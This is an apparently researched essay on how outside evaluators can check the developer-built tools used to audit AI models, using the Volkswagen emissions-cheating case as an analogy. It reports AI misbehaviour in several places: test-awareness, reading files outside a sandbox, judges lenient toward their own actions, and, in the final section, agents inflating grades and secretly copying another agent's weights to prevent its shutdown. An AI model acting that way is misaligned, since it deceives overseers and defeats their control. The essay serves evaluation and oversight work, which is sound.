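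Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to test its emissions, send the results to the EPA and disclose any device or software that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA repeats the tests on some cars in its own laboratory. During a test, the car drives on rollers while equipment collects and analyses the exhaust. Regulations specify the car's speed throughout, and the main test lasts 1,874 seconds, or about half an hour.

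Volkswagen installed undisclosed software that detected standard emissions tests. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and switched off important parts of them in ordinary driving. The EPA had its own staff, laboratory and equipment, so it depended less on the audited party than many auditors do. But it repeated the same standard tests, which gave the software the same cues and produced the same low readings.

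The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. European researchers had found that diesel cars exceeded official emission limits on the road, and the ICCT wanted to compare different emission controls under US driving conditions. The West Virginia researchers were not looking for fraud. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). One of the researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019), later wrote that "serendipity played a major role".

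For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. They identified the cars only as A, B and C. Cars A and B had high emissions, and the university later confirmed that both were Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, WVU Today, 2015). The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The table shows average emissions in the same unit.

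| Test | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main official test, in a laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Thompson and colleagues found that car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, and car B 5 to 20 times. They also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, mostly on highways, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. It met the limit on some flat stretches with the cruise control on, so a short road test in easy conditions could have missed the problem.

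The researchers had good reasons to trust their portable equipment. They calibrated it with gases of known concentration and ran it alongside the California regulator's laboratory equipment while car B went through the main official test. The portable equipment measured 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory measured 0.018, a tiny difference compared with the excess on the road. A separate generator powered the portable equipment so that it wouldn't add to the engine's load.

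Ordinary driving conditions are unlikely to explain all of the Volkswagens' excess emissions. Hills, traffic and the weight of the equipment can raise emissions on the road above those on rollers. However, the researchers started each route with a warm engine, which should have produced less pollution than the cold start in the official test. Car C also stayed close to the limit on most of its routes, though it emitted about ten times the limit in the hills.

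Fiat Chrysler raised this kind of objection to a later study of its diesel vehicles by the same university laboratory. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the company questioned whether the road results were comparable with official tests, and said a law firm suing it appeared to have commissioned the work. Both concerns are reasonable, because an outside tester may also have an interest in the result, but they justify checking the study rather than dismissing it. In January 2017 the EPA alleged that some of Fiat Chrysler's diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks contained an illegal device that altered their emission controls.

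The West Virginia measurements showed a large gap between laboratory and road results, which the EPA could not have found by repeating the standard tests, but they did not show the cause. Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that its controls might be saving the fluid that cleans the exhaust. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and took the good laboratory results as evidence that both cars were working as intended. California's regulator pursued the matter, and in September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software to defeat the tests. By January 2017 the company faced $4.3 billion in US civil and criminal penalties.

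Outside experts told the EPA's inspector general that there had been no clear warning sign. They had assumed that heavy penalties and the risk to a company's reputation would deter fraud. But in 1974 the EPA had brought a case against Volkswagen for failing to disclose two devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars. Since 2015 the EPA has added road measurements and variations on its standard tests, and has used them to catch other manufacturers.

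### Four questions about an instrument

It is not enough to ask whether an instrument is "independent", because the answer may be yes in one respect and no in another. An auditor should ask:

1. Who built it?
2. Who runs it?
3. Who can inspect it?
4. Who can check its output by another route?

An audit's instruments include anything that helps determine the reading. When the EPA tested Volkswagen's cars in its laboratory, the instruments included the cars' own software as well as the rollers and gas analysers. Volkswagen controlled that software, so an auditor who asked only who had made the gas analysers would have missed the problem.

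An audited party that runs the instrument can distort its readings, even if a trustworthy manufacturer built it. The dairy could buy an excellent logger and put the sensor next to the cooling fan, where the air is coldest. The audited party can also distort the results when the auditor runs the instrument. EPA staff tested the Volkswagens themselves, but the cars' software still controlled the emissions they measured.

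An auditor who inspects an instrument can find a fault before it produces a suspicious reading. But the auditor has to be able to see all the relevant parts and know what to look for. The EPA relied on manufacturers to disclose software that altered the emission controls, and Volkswagen did not disclose its software. Even with the code, an inspector might have struggled to find a few deceptive instructions among many legitimate ones.

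An auditor can check an instrument's output by another route without understanding how the instrument works. The West Virginia researchers found the gap without reading Volkswagen's code. But the second measurement has to change whatever could have made the first one wrong. The EPA's repeat tests used different equipment from Volkswagen's but the same driving pattern, so the software could detect both sets of tests.

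An instrument that the audited party built and runs can still provide good evidence if outsiders can check enough of its output in a different way. Outsiders could do this with Volkswagen's cars because they were on sale and anyone could drive one on a public road. An evaluator usually cannot get an unreleased AI model without the developer's help, and so may have to rely much more on inspecting the developer's tools.

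## Tools for examining AI that the developer builds

An evaluator testing an unreleased model depends on the developer's tools. It reaches the model through the developer's interface, reads the developer's logs, and may run tasks in the developer's harness. It may also use the developer's auditing software or AI models. The table answers the four questions about each tool for a typical evaluation before release, though particular agreements differ.

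| Tool | Who built it? | Who runs it? | Who can inspect it? | Who can check its output by another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (API) | The developer | The developer | The developer | Hardly anyone before release; any customer afterwards |
| Harness | The developer, the evaluator or somebody else | Usually the evaluator | Anyone who has the code | The evaluator, with a second harness |
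| Logs and log search | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless it grants access | Outsiders who hold related records |
| Published auditing software | Often a developer | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone who can reach the model |
| Tools that read internal activity | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | People with access to the model's weights | The same people, and partly anyone who can observe the model's conduct |
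| Analysis model | A developer | The developer, on evidence the evaluator sends | The developer, and only in part | Anyone who can read the original evidence |

### The interface and the harness

When an evaluator sends a question through an API, the developer's computers select a model and its settings, pass the question through any safety filters, and return an answer. Because the evaluator sees only the answer and any labels attached to it, the evaluator may be testing a different model than it intended.

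A change to a developer's API has accidentally caused an outside tester to mislabel its results. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in material the model reads. It tested some Claude models with and without "thinking" (a chain of thought). Anthropic had changed its API so that the newest models reasoned unless the tester switched this off, so some runs Gray Swan had labelled "without thinking" included it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Gray Swan found the mistake itself, but earlier system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) had already included the results.

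Safety filters can also obscure which model a test is measuring. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and when a filter on Fable blocks a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In one of Gray Swan's coding tests, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure may be fair to the product, since customers get the same substitute, but it reveals very little about the new model. The result on the 369 requests doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking.

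Anthropic published this breakdown, but evaluators of the earlier Fable 5 sometimes had to work it out themselves. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

A dishonest developer could send evaluators a better-behaved model than the one it sells. An evaluator should confirm which model it is testing, as an auditor confirms a debt with the customer who owes it. It can ask the developer to state the version and settings in writing, save the labels that come with each answer, and ask the model the same questions at the start and end of the evaluation. After release, it can repeat those questions through an ordinary customer account. A difference in the answers does not prove cheating. For example, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better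 at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The harness affects a model's score through its instructions, tools, time limits and scoring program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on a set of command-line tasks in a harness called Terminus-2 and 64.7% in OpenAI's own harness. In a different test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well in an experimental harness as in Anthropic's standard one.

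An evaluator that insists on its own harness may underestimate what a model can do. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness for outside assessors. But a developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous skills could supply a harness with a short time limit or a missing tool.

The scoring may also differ from its description. Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Fable 5 in June 2026 because the card had described a change to one test's grading that was not yet in place for the published scores. An evaluator can look for such errors by running test data through the harness and checking that it correctly scores an easy task, an impossible task and one with a deliberately wrong answer. The evaluator can then rerun a sample of the real tasks in a second harness.

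Neither check is possible if the harness is secret. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, says that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest results in the Fable 5 card. Some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

### Logs and the search that selects them

To learn how a developer's agents behave inside the company, an evaluator needs the company's logs. These may contain millions of transcripts, so somebody searches them with keywords or an AI classifier, and the evaluator reads the matches.

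Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence of an AI agent's actions by who could have altered it. They rank the agent's own account lowest. A log that the developer controls is better because the agent cannot change it, though the developer can. If an outside witness holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, later changes become detectable. Records from protected computing systems that also guard against false entries when they are first recorded rank highest.

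A record that nobody has altered may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a system that checked 3,413 public web addresses and fingerprinted what it read. At 82 addresses, the software stopped at a size limit and might have missed content beyond it, so those fingerprints were correct only for the part it had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the recording finished, what group it came from, and what it excludes and why.

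The search can miss misconduct even when the log is complete, because an engineer may not foresee how an agent will describe it, or a dishonest developer could choose search terms that avoid it. The completeness test works in both cases, with records of the evaluator's own test runs as the outside source. The evaluator should also write some of the searches.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the search rejected is a weak test of the search. Suppose the search selects 1,000 transcripts from a million, and the evaluator reads 300 of the others and finds nothing. The evaluator can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the rejected transcripts matter, but 1% is almost 10,000 transcripts. Serious misconduct may be much rarer than that. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a random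 sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including a case. The evaluator can test the search better by adding invented transcripts of misconduct to a copy of the log and counting how many the search finds.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri and Bloom are free programs that use AI models to test other AI models. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment (the examination for unintended or harmful behaviour) of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, used a version before release, according to Anthropic. An audit with Petri has four steps:

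1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore, such as an office assistant that has made a costly mistake.
2. An auditor model plays the user, invents the results of any tools, and talks to the model under test. It can go back and try a different approach.
3. A judge model scores the transcript for conduct such as deception.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts that look worrying.

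Petri is for exploration, while Bloom measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain that one AI agent first analyses a description of the behaviour. Agents then write many scenarios that might elicit it and act them out with the model under test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

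Anyone can inspect the code of both programs, so hidden tricks in the code are less of a concern than the models the programs call. Gupta and colleagues found that the result could depend heavily on which model acted out the scenarios. When they tested a planted trait called "increasing pep", most of the models they tried produced a gap of about six points between the altered model and the normal one, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only one point. An honest evaluator who used GPT-5 might have reported that the trait was barely present. The remedy is to repeat part of the audit with a different auditor model and judge.

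The model under test may also notice that the situation is artificial. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had already added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

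Material from the developer can make audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real code, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions a model is given in a product). A measure of how well the transcripts passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often the models cheated did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic audits had not been misleading about cheating.

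A developer acting in bad faith could train a model to behave well on Petri's published seeds without improving its behavior elsewhere. Anthropic states that, except where marked, the evaluations in its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 did not share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. An evaluator can avoid relying on that statement by writing new seeds and keeping them private. Auditors similarly avoid telling a client in advance which warehouse's stock they will count.

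Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that the industry will see Petri's results as neutral and credible (Anthropic, announcing the third version). Meridian now maintains it with a team from the AI Security Institute and offers more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The two groups also built Dish, an add-on that runs the audit inside a product's real software, with its real instructions and tools (Meridian Labs). Anthropic no longer decides what goes into future versions of Petri. The handover does not change the accuracy of existing audits, and an evaluator can still pick a Claude model as the judge.

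### Tools that read a model's internal activity

To answer a question, a model calculates a vast set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers record activations as the model processes many texts, then train a second program to find patterns in them. A probe, like those Goyal and colleagues used, is trained to detect one thing, such as lying. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many "features", each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea. Researchers name a feature based on the texts that activate it. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to an answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

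Anthropic tried using all of these except simple probes to examine Opus 4.6. Such tools can reveal things that conversation cannot. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity linked to the model's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better than it was. An evaluator with only API access could not have run that experiment.

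These tools can mislead even honest researchers, because the names of the features are interpretations. A feature called "deception" might also respond to crime novels. If no deception feature activates, the model may be honest, or the tool may not detect this model's form of deception. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for instance, did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. A developer acting in bad faith could run a dozen analyses and show the evaluator only the most reassuring one.

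Auditors would treat the developer's interpretability team as a management's expert. The evaluator should choose the inputs and ask for the results of every analysis the team ran. The evaluator can also ask the team to strengthen or suppress a feature, and watch how the model behaves while they do. If suppressing a feature labeled "deception" does not change how often the model lies, the label is probably wrong.

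### The developer's model as an analyst

An evaluator with 10,000 transcripts can have an AI model read them, answer set questions about each and summarise the findings. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, which a later section covers. Developers also use models this way, as when Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in records of Mythos 5.1's training.

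An analysis model may misunderstand a technical transcript or judge it by the wrong standard. It may also be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. In principle, a developer could train an analysis model to play down evidence against the company.

The natural check is reperformance, in which people score a random sample of the transcripts, including some that the model passed as harmless, without seeing its answers. The evaluator can also remove the name of the model that produced each transcript and mix in cases with known answers. These checks require access to the original evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly with auditors. That would protect secrets, but if the developer's own model wrote the summary and nobody outside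 the company could read the original, the evaluator would be relying on the developer for both the evidence and its interpretation.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Opus 4.6

A developer's model can also affect an evaluation by working on the evaluation software. In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its evaluation process relied increasingly on its own models. Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic noted the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It added that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand as models improve and schedules stay tight.

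Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because the model may have helped debug some of the evaluations that looked for those goals. Anthropic also had other evidence, including reports from staff who used the model and tests by the AI Security Institute. But even a model without bad goals could spoil an evaluation by introducing an ordinary bug that raises its own scores, and a tired engineer might approve the change.

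Under the code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), an accountant who repaired the system that measured their own work would face a self-review threat. The code does not cover AI models, but similar remedies would work when a model edits the software used to test it. Someone who understands the software and did not help write it should review each change, and the team can rerun a sample of tests on a copy that the model never edited.

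The disclosure was voluntary. The forecaster Peter Wildeford credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*). In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model, published days after the card, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misconduct was very low but not negligible. It also had the impression that other misbehaviour might have gone undetected, and recommended deeper study of the model's awareness of being tested.

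Anthropic has since given its models a more formal role in its assessments. Before publishing the September 2026 card, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with discussions on the company's internal messaging system. The model judged the draft accurate and unusually candid, but listed omissions. For example, the card did not individually describe two observations that staff had grouped with a related incident it did report. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe those two and considered them less concerning.

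This review resembles an internal audit, since the reviewer knew the company's affairs and found real gaps but belonged to the audited party. Anthropic calls the review experimental. In the same card, it acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, had caught some recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment.

### Testing the tools on planted faults

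An AI auditing tool can be tested on a model with a deliberately planted fault, which serves the same purpose as test data. A good tool should find the fault and should not report it in an otherwise identical model that lacks it.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 hidden instructions to adopt one of ten quirks, such as forming inappropriate emotional bonds with users. For each quirk, Bloom produced 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the normal one, and the researchers repeated this three times. The models that ran and judged the conversations did not have access to the hidden instructions.

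Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means ranking the transcripts in exactly the same order as the humans, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both models an advantage.

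These are good results, but ten quirks is a small number. Even if they were a random sample of everything that could go wrong with a model, detecting nine out of ten would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The researchers also specified what Bloom should look for, so the test shows that it can measure a known fault but not that it would discover others. Quirks that come from written instructions may also be easier to bring out than ones that a model acquired in training or tries to hide.

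Another limit is that the people who built the tool also chose the faults. Nothing suggests that Gupta and colleagues picked easy ones, and they published the case in which Bloom found no difference. But a developer could make almost any tool look good by planting only the faults it catches, just as the wholesaler could supply test entries that its stock program was sure to handle. The test would be more convincing if an outsider planted the faults, included some unaltered models and did not tell the people running the tool which models were which. The results should include false alarms as well as missed faults. The METR researcher who spent weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitors ran a test of this general kind, as an outsider who chose the misconduct that the monitors had to catch.

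Readers also need to know exactly what a test covered. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system (Anthropic, 2026). A monitoring system can fail even if its key component works, for example if that component never receives the relevant transcripts.

### When an evaluator should replace the tool

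The best argument for using the developer's tools is that nobody else can make some of them. Only the developer can record an unreleased model's activations or supply the real instructions from its products. Its engineers also know which settings bring out the model's full ability. An evaluator with a week could spend most of it building a harness that might have more bugs than the developer's. Outsiders can also find and correct mistakes in published tools such as Petri.

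Critics can reply that a developer benefits if its tools miss its faults, and that the tools look for whatever its engineers consider a fault. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, not just confirm those a company has selected. If every evaluator also used the same free software, such as Petri with the same seeds and the same judge, their audits could all miss the same problem.

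An evaluator can address much of this criticism without rebuilding all of the developer's tools. It can fairly easily replace the seeds, log searches, scoring rules and judge models, which largely determine what an audit finds. The interface and the tools for reading activations are much harder to replace, so the evaluator has to test them instead.

An evaluator has reason to check a tool that the developer built, but not to reject it on that basis alone. A tool is unfit to support a conclusion if the evaluator can neither inspect it nor check enough of its output in a way that would expose likely errors. It is also unfit if the developer can change it during the evaluation without the evaluator knowing, or if it has missed planted faults of the kind the evaluator wants to rule out. In any of these cases, the evaluator should treat the tool's evidence as missing, and qualify the conclusion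 or decline to give one. The same rules apply to an evaluator's own untested harness.

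## When the examining model and the examined model share errors

An evaluator with thousands of transcripts may ask one AI model to check another's work. Even if nobody intends to mislead, the check may add little, because both models can make the same error for the same reason, such as shared training data or a shared tool. The EPA's repeat tests of Volkswagen's cars had this kind of common-cause error, because they used the same driving pattern as the manufacturer.

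### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers often guard against breakdowns by installing a spare. If a pump fails once in 1,000 uses and its spare fails independently at the same rate, both will fail once in a million uses. But a flood in the pump room would stop both. In reliability engineering, the "beta factor" is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. With a beta factor of 5%, both pumps would fail about once in 20,000 uses, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

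Some engineers hoped to protect software in the same way. Several people would each write a program from the same specification, and the system would run all the versions and follow the majority. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and checked its answers against a well-tested reference program.

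Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. At these rates, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only for 0. The students had probably not copied each other, because programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing may also remove the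 unusual faults and leave the common ones.

This was one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may be less reliable together than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and found that slightly different working conditions would probably not have helped much. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models writing in three programming languages. On average, groups of AI-written programs were more reliable than single ones, so a second version can be worth having even if its errors are not independent.

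### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². To allow for shared errors, let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means the misses are independent and 1 means the reviewers always miss the same faults.

Record each reviewer's result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of each result is p(1 − p). The covariance, which measures how far the two misses occur together more often than by chance, is the probability that both miss minus p². Correlation is the covariance divided by the variance (when both reviewers have the same variance), so:

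> r = (probability that both miss − p²) / p(1 − p)

Rearranging gives:

> probability that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. The second therefore catches the remaining (1 − p)(1 − r). The table shows the results for 1,000 faults when each reviewer misses 10% of them.

| Correlation (r) | Faults the first reviewer misses | Faults both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
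|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.44 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Each reviewer catches 90% of all faults in every row. An evaluator who tested only the second reviewer would therefore see the same score whether it caught many of the faults the first reviewer missed or none of them.

A related formula gives the "effective number" of reviewers in a larger panel. Averaging the results of n independent reviewers divides the variance by n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger than that, so the average is only as precise as one from this many independent reviewers:

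> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine reviewers and a correlation of 0.44, the effective number of reviewers is 9 / 4.52, or about 2. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 2.3 here.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, not the chance that every reviewer misses a fault. To work out that chance, an evaluator needs to know why the errors are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a point they credit to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Suppose again that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44. If reviewers who share a component all miss certain faults, nine reviewers could all miss about 46 faults in 1,000. If faults instead vary smoothly in difficulty, nine reviewers might all miss only about 9 in 1,000. Both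 explanations give the same results for one or two reviewers, so telling them apart requires testing at least three reviewers on the same faults.

### Errors that AI judges share

Researchers have measured these correlations mainly by having AI models judge answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 examples had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label.

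The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

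Ambiguity in some of these examples doesn't explain the whole result. Even when at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people across three sets of examples. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. In another test, where the judges had to pick the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the judges were worth 1.99 independent ones.

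Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 350 models and found that those from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

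Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors can distort an evaluation. When they used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models, it marked shared mistakes as correct. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

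Newer models also seem to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each pair hardly changed the correlation among leading models. The experiment did not identify the cause.

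Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence. The average correlation between a leading model and a smaller one with downloadable weights was only 0.07. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that a smaller model would catch about 57% of a leading model's errors, compared with 50% for a second leading model. But it would also disagree with about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, compared with about 6% for the second leading model. An evaluator with enough people to check the disagreements might accept that, but one with only a week to finish probably could not.

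A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between ordinary language models and specialised "decision models". Possible causes included shared training, reading instructions too literally and a tendency to avoid giving top marks, but the data did not show which were responsible.

These studies all tested the scoring or classification of answers, not auditing. The correlations might be higher or lower when a model searches long transcripts for misconduct, so an evaluator should measure them on its own material. It could plant known faults in transcripts and record which ones each analysis model misses. This test needs many faults. Even with 500 faults and a 10% miss rate, the first model would miss only about 50, and the estimated share of those that the second model catches could be off by 14 percentage points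 either way.

### Judges that favour their own output

A judge can also favour text that resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure, because a model may rate its own answer highly when that answer really is better. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of each answer and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from the same family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was small but comparable to the gap in scores between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of two similar models scored higher.

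*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) compared how model judges ranked their own medical answers with how a panel of outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about the same amount. This happened even when the judges could not see which model had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Removing model names from transcripts is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

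*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to auditing. It tested ten models on judging the safety or correctness of actions. In one condition, a model acted and then rated the action in the same conversation. In the other, it rated the same action in a new conversation. Because the action did not change, neither its quality nor its style could explain a difference in the ratings.

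Models often rated an action as safer or more correct in the conversation where they had taken it than in a new one. In one test, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 in the original one. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

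An evaluator can avoid much of this bias by giving the analysis model each transcript in a new conversation. However, Khullar and colleagues warn that developers may overrate a monitor if they test it only on actions taken by people or other models, because it may be more lenient when checking its own. A new conversation also doesn't help the model detect a kind of misconduct it never learned to recognise.

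### Leniency on purpose

Shared blind spots and a preference for familiar text can affect a judge's scores without any intention to protect the other model. A model might also recognise another model's misconduct and choose not to report it. To test for this, an evaluator could show a judge the same transcript twice, mentioning only once that a low score will lead to the other model's shutdown. A judge with a blind spot would miss the misconduct both times, whereas one protecting the other model would give a higher score when told about the shutdown.

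Some experimental evidence points to deliberate leniency. In a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, researchers had AI agents grade or manage another agent that faced shutdown. Some agents inflated the grade, and some secretly copied the other agent's weights to another server. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song said the prompts had not mentioned protecting the other agent. The agents learned about their past relationship with it from documents they found while doing the task.

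*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study with five models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios and was stronger when the two agents had worked well together. Its size was less certain, and for Gemini 3 Flash the results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning included an acknowledgment that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so, which looks more like a choice than an oversight.

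The replication found no sign of special loyalty to other AI systems. When the researchers replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the agent. A sympathetic human examiner might do the same, which accountants would call a familiarity threat.

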